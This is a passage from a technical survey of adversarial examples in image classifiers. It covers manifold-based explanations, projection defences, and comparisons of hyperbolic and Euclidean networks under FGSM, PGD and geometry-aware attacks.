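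Adversarial training covers only balls of radius ε around the training points. For a two-dimensional surface of area A in d-dimensional space, with N training points, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's upper bound on the fraction of the tube (all points within ε of the surface) inside these balls simplifies to 2πε²N/(dA). They tested this on two parallel squares of side 20, placed 2 apart, with 450 training points. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover both squares completely, but by the formula they fill at most 35% of the tube in 10 dimensions, 3.5% in 100 and 0.7% in 500. A network trained against PGD with ε = 1 still had adversarial examples at smaller perturbation sizes, and the size needed shrank as the codimension grew. Using 6,498 training points helped but did not solve the problem.

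A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors on the same data, because a point directly above one square is still closest to the training points beneath it. This result depends on dense sampling, which is impossible when the surface has many dimensions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives the example of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is typically 1.64 from a point on the inner one, so the classifier gives the outer point the wrong label.

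Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report 78% accuracy for a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. No classifier can beat chance at that budget, so the figure overstates the classifier's robustness. They measured it with an attack aimed at a different model, and an attack they designed for nearest neighbours did fool the classifier.

Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment with two concentric circles in a plane, to which they added extra dimensions. They measured how close FGSM perturbations were to being perpendicular to the circle. The last column of this table gives the share expected for random directions, which follows from geometry alone.

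| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the attack points off the surface clearly more than a random direction would, but at codimension 500 it is slightly less perpendicular than a random direction. Almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the manifold when the codimension is high, so we learn little about the network from finding that attacks on images are too. A projection defence can still help, because it removes the perpendicular part of the attack whatever its cause.

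### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation of why the decision boundary lies so close to natural images. They trained a network to separate red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet inside a cube. The resulting boundary was nearly parallel to the sheet and very close to it, instead of forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect. Shallow dimples in the boundary passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones.

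The dimpled manifold model divides training into two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves towards the data manifold and stays close to it. In the second, dimples form in the boundary and put each training example on its correct side. Gentle dimples are easier to learn than sharp ones, and they suffice if the network's score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold. An attacker then needs only a small step off the manifold to cross the boundary. On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, which requires sharper bends and so reduces accuracy somewhat.

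The evidence on real images is weaker than the picture suggests. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. They divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part, so a higher ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold. They also measured how much of the change in the classifier's scores the on-manifold part alone produced.

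| Dataset | Ratio, adversarial | Ratio, random direction | On-manifold share of the effect | Manifold's share of all dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7.0 | 8% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.9 | 4% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 2% | 2.4% |

On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations were less perpendicular than random directions. Shamir and colleagues take the small on-manifold effect as a sign that networks rely mainly on off-manifold directions. But in a linear classifier with randomly oriented weights, on-manifold directions would account for a share of the effect equal to their share of the dimensions, and the last two columns almost agree for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The results therefore fit the dimpled manifold model and a network with no special preference for perpendicular directions equally well.

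Evidence for the clinging phase is also limited for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), but it was already small at the start.

The autoencoder is a further weakness. For CIFAR-10 it was trained only on planes and cars, and its reconstructions were on average an ℓ₂ distance of 7.88 from the originals, while the average adversarial perturbation was about 0.30. The mean squared error reported for the same autoencoder implies a distance of only about 0.55, which is inconsistent with 7.88 but still larger than the perturbation. The average reconstruction distances were 2.1 for MNIST and 38.8 for ImageNet.

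Shamir and colleagues leave open why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. In a rival account, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) propose that images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people ignore. Adversarial examples fool other networks because different networks learn the same patterns. In their best-known experiment, they trained a new network only on adversarial images labelled with the attacker's target class, and it still classified many unaltered test images correctly. Shamir and colleagues reply that the attack shifts the whole sheet of images to the other side of the old boundary, and that a network trained on the shifted sheet bends its boundary back to nearly the same place. They regard the two accounts as compatible.

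Off-manifold fragility may arise without dimples. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers data on a linear subspace and a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained. Each gradient step adds a combination of training images to the weights. These images lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove for two-layer networks that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space makes off-manifold attacks easier without reducing accuracy on natural data.

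### Two concentric spheres

Nobody knows the exact manifold of photographs, so in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task with a known one, usually called Adversarial Spheres. One class consists of all points at distance 1 from the origin of a 500-dimensional space, and the other of all points at distance 1.3. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

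Gilmer and colleagues attacked the classifier with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the point on its sphere, so its true class cannot change. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

A simpler network makes it easier to see how this can happen. Its boundary is the ellipsoid

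α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is the input after a rotation. It classifies both spheres perfectly only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than half of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. At a random point on the inner sphere, each z² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient and the individual mistakes cancel out. An attacker moves along the sphere towards an axis whose coefficient exceeds 1, where they no longer cancel.

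*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) constructs similar errors by hand for a classifier that ignores some coordinates. The construction starts from a point on the outer sphere, shrinks the used coordinates until the classifier assigns the point to the inner sphere, then enlarges the ignored ones until the point is back on the outer sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that rare errors must be close to most points, whatever the model. For a given error rate, the arrangement that keeps errors furthest away on average is a cap around one pole. In n dimensions, though, a typical coordinate of a point on the unit sphere is only about 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap that contains a fraction μ of the sphere starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.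 This height is also roughly the largest possible average distance to the nearest error. For n = 500 it gives:

| Error rate | Largest average distance to an error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.27 |

Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing errors by a factor of about 10,000. Three architectures came close to the limit, so the only way to gain much robustness on this task is to make fewer errors.

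The experiment refutes the claim that adversarial examples always lie off the manifold, but it is a poor guide to how common on-manifold examples are among photographs. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in 500-dimensional space (codimension 1), so almost all the directions in which an attacker can move a point lie along the surface. If natural images vary in about 20 dimensions, the limit on the average distance to the nearest error is much looser. On a sphere in 20-dimensional space, a 1% error rate allows an average distance of about 0.5. Gilmer and colleagues found no on-manifold errors when they trained the network in fewer than 100 dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were under-sampled, and that off-manifold examples exist even when a classifier labels the whole manifold correctly.

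The bound does not carry over to MNIST either. Gilmer and colleagues describe a set that contains 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the set is 6.59. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, the average distance from a digit to an error was 1.3, so robustness could improve a lot without any gain in accuracy.

### On-manifold examples as generalisation errors

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) studied both kinds of example on the same images. The researchers created a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they generated the images, they knew the manifold exactly.

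They first ran ordinary PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and searched for the manifold point nearest to each adversarial example. The nearest point was almost always the original letter. This is encouraging for projection, but the search fixed the font and letter at their true values and varied only shift, shear, scale and rotation. A real defence does not know the letter, since that is what the classifier has to determine.

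Stutz and colleagues searched for on-manifold adversarial examples by perturbing the settings that generate an image instead of its pixels. This produced slightly different but valid letters that the classifier got wrong. Such examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. For real images of handwriting and clothing, they trained a separate generative network for each class and perturbed the network's input code.

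They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new data. This is partly true by definition, since an on-manifold example is a natural image that the classifier gets wrong. The experiment also shows that errors found by deliberate search become rarer as errors on random test images do, so more data and better classifiers should reduce them. The relationship was weaker for images of clothing, where the generative networks were less accurate.

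### Intrinsic dimension in recent theory

Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and follow the gradient until a network is more than 90% confident in a chosen class, then measure how many dimensions the resulting images vary in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied in fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250.

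The correlation between high dimension and fragility is less informative than it seems, because the two are partly the same measurement. An undefended network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so the sampled images are still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every dimension. The work confirms that networks confidently label a vast range of images that are nothing like natural ones, as one would expect from the codimension argument, but it does not measure on-manifold errors.

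Two other recent works are less closely related to image defences. *Robust Graph Condensation via Classification Complexity Mitigation* (2025) proves that attacks raise the intrinsic dimension of condensed graphs, which are small synthetic substitutes for large sets of linked data. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) formally distinguishes how vulnerable points on the manifold are from how well a particular attack can exploit that vulnerability.

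### Limits of projection

Suppose a defender knew the manifold exactly. Let x be a natural image, x′ an attacked version within distance ε of x, and π(x′) the manifold point nearest to x′. Since x is also on the manifold, π(x′) is no further from x′ than x is. So π(x′) is within ε of x′ and within 2ε of x. If the surfaces of different classes are more than 2ε apart, π(x′) belongs to the same class as x.

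After projection, the classifier receives only natural images, so an attacker can exploit only its on-manifold errors. If a misclassified natural image lies within ε of x, the attacker can submit it and the projection will return it unchanged. On the two spheres, projection rescales each input to length 1 or 1.3, whichever is closer, so it does not change an adversarial example whose length is already 1.

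A perfect projection could still be useful. When Shamir and colleagues restricted PGD to their approximate CIFAR-10 manifold, the average distance to an adversarial example rose from about 0.30 to 1.87, well above the usual ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. But this is an average over two classes, and some images will have much closer adversarial examples.

In practice, a defender has to learn the projection, and the learned version may miss π(x′) by up to η. Its output may then be as far as η off the manifold, where the classifier is fragile, and up to 2ε + η from the original image. An attacker who knows the projection network can search for inputs whose reconstruction errors push the classifier towards a wrong label. To be safe, the classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius η around the manifold, which is the original problem with η in place of ε. For the CIFAR-10 autoencoder, even the lower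 estimate of the average error, 0.55, is larger than the usual perturbation budget. A better generative model would reduce η but would not remove the classifier's errors on the manifold itself. Athalye's group had already found such errors when attacking Defense-GAN, which projects images with a generative network.

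## Hyperbolic and Euclidean image classifiers compared under standard attacks

Unlike projection defences, which change the input, a hyperbolic embedding changes only the space in which the network separates its classes. Five research groups have attacked hyperbolic image classifiers and closely matched Euclidean ones. The hyperbolic network is usually a few percentage points more accurate under attack, but mostly at small perturbation budgets, and some of the gain probably has little to do with curvature.

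### Feature clipping

The first hybrid networks were less accurate than ordinary ones even without an attack. Guo and colleagues measured the gap on four datasets, including CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Dataset | Euclidean | Hybrid | Hybrid with clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.12% | 94.42% | 99.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.81% | 88.82% | 94.76% |
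| CIFAR-100 | 76.24% | 72.26% | 75.88% |
| ImageNet | 69.82% | 65.74% | 68.45% |

They attribute the poor results to vanishing gradients. In their derivation, the gradient that reaches the ordinary layers contains the factor (1 − ‖x‖²)²/4, where x is the embedding. This factor is 0.25 at the centre of the ball and about 0.0001 at radius 0.99, so an image embedded near the edge hardly changes the ordinary layers, even if the network misclassifies it. When they trained a small network on MNIST with two-dimensional embeddings, the embeddings started near the centre and drifted to the edge. By the end of training, the gradient had faded and the loss was rising slightly.

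Their remedy, feature clipping, caps the length of the flat feature vector v before the exponential map:

CLIP(v) = min(1, r/‖v‖) · v.

A vector shorter than r passes through unchanged, and a longer one is shortened to length r but keeps its direction. With r = 1, the value used throughout, every embedding lies within a hyperbolic distance of 2 from the centre, which is radius 0.76 in the ball. The unclipped hybrid also had a very loose cap of 15 to avoid numerical errors. A softer alternative, a penalty on long embeddings, reached only 92.71% on CIFAR-10.

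Clipping confines the network to the part of the ball where hyperbolic distances differ least from flat ones. Guo and colleagues argue that this region is still clearly curved, so clipping does not work by making the network nearly Euclidean. They give the example of a triangle inside the region whose angles add up to 122 degrees instead of 180.

### Attacks on clipped networks

Guo and colleagues attacked the clipped hybrids and their Euclidean counterparts with FGSM and PGD. On MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, they used FGSM with budgets from 0.05 to 0.3 and 40-step PGD with budgets from 0.05 to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, they used 7-step PGD with budgets of 0.8/255, 1.6/255 and 3.2/255. The clipped hybrids were more accurate in every test.

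The CIFAR-10 tests are mild because the largest budget is 40% of the usual 8/255, and 7 steps is very few for an evaluation. The lead in robust accuracy also disappeared when both networks were adversarially trained. Guo and colleagues found a gap again only when they attacked with larger budgets than they had used in training. They trained on MNIST with FGSM at a budget of 0.05, then attacked with FGSM at two to six times that budget.

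| Network | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | 94.5% | 67.9% | 42.2% |
| Hybrid | 81.1% | 46.6% | 17.2% |
| Hybrid with clipping | 93.3% | 75.0% | 46.3% |

At 0.1 the Euclidean network was still slightly ahead. The clipped network led by 7 points at 0.2 and by 4 at 0.3. However, both networks had trained on this one-step attack, and a many-step attack might well have lowered both scores much further.

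The two hybrid rows are more informative because these networks have the same geometry and differ only in whether they use clipping, which added between 12 and 29 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that clipping reduces the adversarial noise as it passes through the network. If so, it should also help in flat space, but they did not clip the Euclidean network. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of curvature from the effect of clipping.

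### Fully hyperbolic networks

Making the whole network hyperbolic might help more than making only the output layer hyperbolic. *Poincaré ResNet* (Van Spengler, Berkhout and Mettes, 2023) rebuilds a standard image network in the Poincaré ball, representing every pixel as a hyperbolic point and using hyperbolic versions of convolution, normalisation and addition. The networks use a curvature of −0.1 because those with a curvature of −1 learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

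A 32-layer Poincaré network was more robust to FGSM on CIFAR-10, at budgets from 0.8/255 to 3.2/255, than two Euclidean networks of the same depth and width, one with an ordinary output layer and one with a hyperbolic output layer. All three had similar clean accuracy. This is a reasonable first comparison, but FGSM alone is weak evidence of how the networks would perform in the worst case within the budget.

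A setting unrelated to curvature also affected the results of this experiment. Batch normalisation rescales a network's features by their mean and variance. During training it computes these from the current batch of images, and at test time it normally uses stored averages, called running statistics. The Poincaré network had no running statistics, so van Spengler and colleagues switched them off in the Euclidean networks as well. With them on, the Euclidean networks were slightly more accurate on clean images but far more vulnerable to the attack. Switching them off made the comparison fairer, since a study that left them on could have credited the whole difference to curvature. However, without running statistics the label a network gives one image depends on the other images in its batch, so the measured robustness may not carry over to normal use.

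Bdeir, Schwethelm and Landwehr (2023), in *Fully Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, built a similar network in the Lorentz model and tested it more thoroughly. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, five of each kind, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. The table gives mean accuracy. In the "partly hyperbolic" networks, two of the four main blocks and the output layer are hyperbolic.

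| Network | Clean | FGSM, 3.2/255 | PGD, 0.8/255 | PGD, 1.6/255 | PGD, 3.2/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | 77.7% | 40.0% | 64.4% | 49.8% | 26.3% |
| Hybrid, Poincaré | 77.2% | 37.5% | 63.4% | 48.4% | 23.8% |
| Hybrid, Lorentz | 78.0% | 40.5% | 64.2% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| Partly hyperbolic, Lorentz | 78.8% | 42.8% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 30.3% |
| Fully hyperbolic, Lorentz | 78.1% | 43.5% | 65.0% | 52.3% | 31.8% |

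The Poincaré hybrid follows the recipe of Guo and colleagues, including the clipping, but it was less robust than the Euclidean network at every budget. Bdeir and colleagues note that this contradicts the earlier result. They tuned the cap between 0.8 and 5 and usually found r = 1 best, so a poorly chosen cap probably does not explain the difference. The earlier result came from a different architecture and from CIFAR-10, so both results may be correct, but a clipped hyperbolic output layer evidently does not always improve robustness.

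The fully hyperbolic network led by 5.5 points at 3.2/255, which is large compared with the standard deviation of about half a point between training runs. Bdeir and colleagues had expected it to do better because hyperbolic distances should separate classes more widely. However, they did not measure this separation under attack, and the networks also differ in how they normalise and add features.

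At a perturbation budget of 0.8/255, the lead is only 0.6 points. It grows with the budget up to 3.2/255, but it must shrink again as both networks' accuracy approaches zero. The fully hyperbolic network's accuracy fell by 20 points when the budget doubled from 1.6/255 to 3.2/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, a network with 32% accuracy at 3.2/255 would probably have almost zero accuracy.

The fully hyperbolic network is also slow to train. On the same graphics card, a pass through the training data took it 62 seconds, even after software optimisation, compared with 7 for the Euclidean network. Adversarial training with 7-step PGD takes about eight gradient computations per update instead of one, so it would slow the Euclidean network by a similar factor. For the same computing time, a defender could probably gain much more robustness by adversarially training the Euclidean network than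 by switching to the hyperbolic one.

### Hyperbolic contrastive learning

Yue, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperbolic Contrastive Learning*, tested at the usual attack budget. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels, using two altered copies of each image, made for example by cropping and recolouring. The network learns to place the two copies close together and copies of different images far apart. Yue and colleagues measured closeness by hyperbolic distance instead of by angle. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features.

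They applied this to an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and ran a white-box ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Closeness measured by | Clean | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Angle | 79.71% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Hyperbolic distance | 83.02% | 0.09% |
| Adversarial | Angle | 72.94% | 26.57% |
| Adversarial | Hyperbolic distance | 73.45% | 29.94% |

Without adversarial training, the hyperbolic network was as vulnerable as the network trained on angles. The 0.09% is 9 of the 10,000 test images. With adversarial training, the hyperbolic network's accuracy was 3.4 points higher under attack and half a point higher on clean images. Further adversarial training with labels raised its accuracy under attack to 32.61%, but Yue and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the network trained on angles. All of these numbers are well below the 53.4% average of the RobustBench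 models, although most of those models learned from labels throughout.

The finished classifier consists of ordinary layers and a linear output. A clear advantage of this design is that the hyperbolic projection has been removed, so it cannot mask gradients during an attack. If the 3.4-point lead holds up in repeated runs, it reflects what the network learned.

It is less clear that the network learned it from curvature. Yue and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1 before the exponential map, and they call this step vital. All embeddings then lie at the same distance from the centre, and the hyperbolic distance between two of them depends only on the angle θ between the vectors. With their setting of c = 0.6, the formula reduces to

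d(θ) = 1.29 · arcosh(1 + 5.05(1 − cos θ)).

The corresponding measure in ordinary contrastive learning is 2 − 2 cos θ. Both equal 4 when the vectors point in opposite directions, but at 10 degrees the hyperbolic distance is 0.50 and the ordinary measure is only 0.03. The hyperbolic loss therefore pushes pairs that are already close together much more strongly. Applying the same function of the angle in flat space would give an identical loss. The experiment shows that a different penalty on angles may help adversarial training somewhat, but not whether other penalties would work as well.

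### Could obfuscated gradients explain the gains?

The other comparisons attacked networks with curved layers still in place, so obfuscated gradients could account for some of the gains. In the results of Bdeir and colleagues, PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM at every budget, and accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows, so the simplest warning signs of obfuscated gradients are absent. These checks can miss subtler problems. None of the comparisons on photographs isolated the cause by experiment, so the argument below is based on the formulas, with c = 1.

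In exact arithmetic, the edge of the ball does not make gradients vanish. The derivatives listed by van Spengler and colleagues imply that the exponential map multiplies an outward change in the feature vector by 1 − ‖x‖². The conformal factor, 2/(1 − ‖x‖²), cancels this shrinking, so the embedding's hyperbolic distance from the origin always grows twice as fast as the feature vector's length.

The extra factor in the derivation by Guo and colleagues converts a gradient into a suitable step for a parameter that lies in the ball, such as the position of a class boundary. An embedding is an intermediate value, so standard software computes gradients through it by the ordinary chain rule, without this factor, and so does an attacker. The fading gradients that Guo and colleagues observed are real, but rounding errors or a very confident network are more likely causes than this factor.

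The direction of the gradient changes with distance from the centre. The example in the next table has a class boundary through the centre and a feature vector at 60 degrees to the boundary's perpendicular. The table shows how fast the embedding's distance from the boundary changes per unit of change in the feature vector, with and without a cap of r = 1.

| Feature length | Lengthwise, no cap | Sideways, no cap | Lengthwise, capped | Sideways, capped |
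| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.19 |

Only a sideways change can move the embedding across this boundary. Without clipping, the gradient for a long feature vector points mostly along its length, so an attack that follows the gradient may use much of its perturbation budget to shorten the vector, which lowers the network's confidence but doesn't change the label. In flat space, by contrast, the corresponding rates are 0.5 lengthwise and 0.87 sideways at every length. An unclipped hyperbolic layer could therefore make PGD less efficient without making the network more robust.

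Clipping removes the lengthwise part of the gradient for every vector longer than r. For a boundary through the centre, this should make the attack more efficient, since only the useful part remains. Clipping also shrinks the sideways part, but FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a uniformly smaller gradient gives the same attack. Results from another architecture also suggest that the lengthwise part matters little. *Angular Gradient Sign Method* (Jo, Yang and Kim, 2025) splits the shift that FGSM causes in the features of a Poincaré ResNet. The lengthwise part alone left accuracy at 53.44%, the same as on clean images, while the sideways part alone cut it to 25.56%.

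Clipping can still hide some adversarial examples. If a class boundary does not pass through the centre, an attacker might cross it by making the feature vector much shorter. But if the vector has length 5 and the cap is 1, shortening it does not change the output until its length falls below 1, so the gradient does not reveal this route. An adaptive attacker could find it by ignoring the cap when computing gradients, or by adding a term to the loss that rewards shorter vectors, but none of the comparisons included either method.

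A confident network can also hide gradients. The softmax function turns class scores into probabilities, and in the 32-bit arithmetic most networks use, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 when that class's score leads by more than about 17. The part of the gradient that would lower this score is then lost, and at a lead of around 100 so is the rest. With r = 1, the distance to a boundary through the centre is at most 2. A lead of 17 over one rival therefore requires the network to multiply distances by more than 4, which can easily happen in training. Repeating the attacks with Croce and Hein's loss, which does not depend on the scale of the scores, would show whether this affected the results.

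Clipping also has an effect on the geometry itself. In a common form of the hyperbolic output layer, which Mettes and colleagues reproduce, the score of class k for an embedding x is

2‖z_k‖ · arsinh( λ(x) cosh(2b_k) ⟨x, z_k/‖z_k‖⟩ − (λ(x) − 1) sinh(2b_k) ),

where z_k sets the orientation of the class boundary, b_k sets its offset and λ is the conformal factor. Suppose that nearly all feature vectors are longer than the cap of 1. Then nearly all embeddings lie at radius 0.76, where λ is 4.76, and the expression in the outer brackets is an ordinary linear function of the vector's direction. The arsinh function bends the scores, but if the z_k all have the same length, it does not change which class wins. Such a classifier makes the same decisions as a flat linear classifier on feature vectors of fixed length. This is why the missing Euclidean network with clipping matters so much: it may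 be almost the same network.

### A closer control on medical images

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) come closest to the missing comparison in *Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT*. They trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a collection of patches, with four interchangeable output layers. One was linear, and the other three assigned each image to the nearest class prototype in flat, hyperbolic or spherical space. The spherical layer ignores the length of the feature vector, so it is similar to a Euclidean network with clipping.

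They used three medical datasets (blood cells, skin lesions and organs in CT scans), with only 50 training images per class and five random seeds. They attacked only images that all four networks had classified correctly, first with 10-step PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. At 4/255 they added a stronger attack with 20 steps, three random starts and two loss functions, one of which does not depend on the scale of the networks' scores. The table gives the share of images on which the stronger attack succeeded, so lower is better for the defender. The last column is the F1 score on clean organ images, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

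| Output layer | Blood cells | Skin lesions | Organs | Clean F1, organs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 0.506 |
| Flat prototypes | 96.4% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 0.518 |
| Hyperbolic, c = 1 | 93.6% | 96.3% | 89.4% | 0.405 |
| Spherical, c = 1 | 94.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 0.489 |

The hyperbolic network resisted attack best on all three datasets and at all four budgets of the simpler attack. Its advantage was large only on the organ dataset, where the attack still succeeded on nine images out of ten. The hyperbolic network was also the least accurate on clean images in every dataset.

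Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero then retrained it with c = 0.1. In exact arithmetic this should not limit what the network can do, because rescaling the features, prototypes and scores gives the same outputs for any curvature. In practice, the clean score improved in all 15 pairs of training runs, rising to 0.504 for organs. The attack's success rate on organs rose from 89.7% to 99.3%, close to the rate for the other layers. The same change of c in the spherical network raised the success rate by at most 1.5 points.

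Rounding is the most obvious possible cause. To keep embeddings inside the ball, the software moves any point too close to the edge back to radius 1 − 10⁻⁷, in units where the edge is at 1. For c = 1 this happens to feature vectors longer than about 8.4, so the safeguard amounts to feature clipping with r = 8.4. It affected between 40% and 47% of clean images at c = 1 and none at c = 0.1, where the limit on feature length is about 27. The calculation is also inaccurate just inside the limit, where 1 − ‖x‖² is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and a single rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can change it by 15%.

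Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero also report that the outward derivative of the exponential map was close to zero at c = 1. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it may seem, because the derivative is small due to the same factor 1 − ‖x‖² that cancels in exact arithmetic. Their other checks suggest that the gradients did not fail completely, since the pixel gradients were finite and nonzero, and the attack on organs kept getting stronger over its 20 steps, though it did not close the gap. They do not blame the safeguard alone, because they trained the networks at c = 1 and c = 0.1 separately.

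They also froze a network trained with the linear layer on blood cells and trained new output layers on top. The 10-step attack at 4/255 succeeded on 97.5% of images with the hyperbolic layer and on 95.0% with flat prototypes. Some of these runs had as few as three images to attack, so the ranking is weak evidence. Still, the test gives no sign that a hyperbolic output layer makes already learned features more robust.

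Two further attacks could show whether the organ result at c = 1 is genuine. One would compute gradients on a 64-bit copy of the network, where the exponential map does not reach the edge until a feature length of about 19, and apply the resulting images to the original. The other is Square Attack, which needs no gradients. If either attack closes the gap to the other layers, the apparent robustness came from rounding.

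### Missing controls

None of the five comparisons uses AutoAttack, and only Yue and colleagues and Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero test at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Later studies, including those by Jo and colleagues and by van Spengler and colleagues (2024), focus on attacks designed for hyperbolic geometry. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to use AutoAttack at the usual budget to compare a hyperbolic network with a Euclidean one trained with the same feature clipping.

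A useful version of this experiment would also train both networks adversarially, since without that training accuracy at 8/255 is close to zero in either geometry. The experiment would not take much work or computing time for hybrid networks. Clipping takes one line of code, and Bdeir and colleagues found that a hyperbolic output layer lengthened training by about a quarter, or by an eighth with optimised software.

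## Attacks designed for hyperbolic networks

All the comparisons so far used attacks developed for ordinary networks, and these may be less effective against hyperbolic layers. Two groups have therefore designed attacks based on hyperbolic geometry.

Geometry-aware attacks may have little advantage over ordinary white-box attacks, which already differentiate correctly through curved layers, apart from rounding errors. A geometry-aware attack can only do better by using the same derivative more efficiently, for example by taking a different path or pursuing a different objective.

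### Attack steps along curved paths

In 2024, van Spengler and colleagues adapted two standard attacks to curved spaces. They started from the fast gradient method (FGM), which moves an input along the gradient of the loss J itself, where FGSM uses only the gradient's sign:

x′ = x + α∇J(x).

In hyperbolic space, adding two points is not a natural operation, so the Riemannian version follows the straightest path that leaves x in the direction of the gradient:

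x′ = exp_x(α∇J(x)).

Here exp_x is the exponential map at x instead of at the centre. For c = 1 it is

exp_x(v) = x ⊕ tanh(λ(x)‖v‖/2) · v/‖v‖,

where λ is the conformal factor and ⊕ is Möbius addition, the hyperbolic counterpart of adding vectors:

x ⊕ y = [(1 + 2⟨x, y⟩ + ‖y‖²)x + (1 − ‖x‖²)y] / (1 + 2⟨x, y⟩ + ‖x‖²‖y‖²).

Setting α = ε/(λ(x)‖∇J‖) makes the step exactly ε long in hyperbolic distance. Riemannian PGD repeats the step and, after each one, returns the point to the nearest point within the budget:

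x_{t+1} = Π( exp_{x_t}(α∇J(x_t)) ).

In flat space exp_x(v) = x + v, and both formulas reduce to the ordinary attacks.

The Poincaré ball preserves angles, so the loss rises fastest in the same direction in Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry. The ordinary and Riemannian attacks therefore start in the same direction and differ only in how their paths bend. Suppose both start at hyperbolic distance 1.5 from the centre of the disk, with the gradient at right angles to the radius, and travel a hyperbolic distance of 1. The ordinary attack moves in a straight line and ends 24 degrees around the disk, at hyperbolic distance 1.73 from the centre. The Riemannian attack curves outwards and ends 20 degrees around, at distance 1.96.

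Van Spengler's group tried the ordinary and Riemannian attacks on a toy problem of this kind. They generated four classes of points, centred at equal intervals on a circle of hyperbolic radius 1.5, and trained a hyperbolic classifier that labelled 86.7% of the test points correctly. They scaled both attacks to cover the same hyperbolic distance and tried four loss functions. Cross-entropy did the most damage, and the ordinary attack was stronger than the Riemannian one with that loss. The Riemannian attack was stronger with the second most damaging loss, which lowers the score of the predicted class. The gradient of that loss points almost exactly along the shortest path to the class's hyperplane, and the Riemannian attack follows that path. The cross-entropy gradient also depends on the other classes, so following a hyperbolic path has no particular advantage. The group warns that the results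 depend heavily on the dataset and the classifier's parameters.

### Tests on image networks

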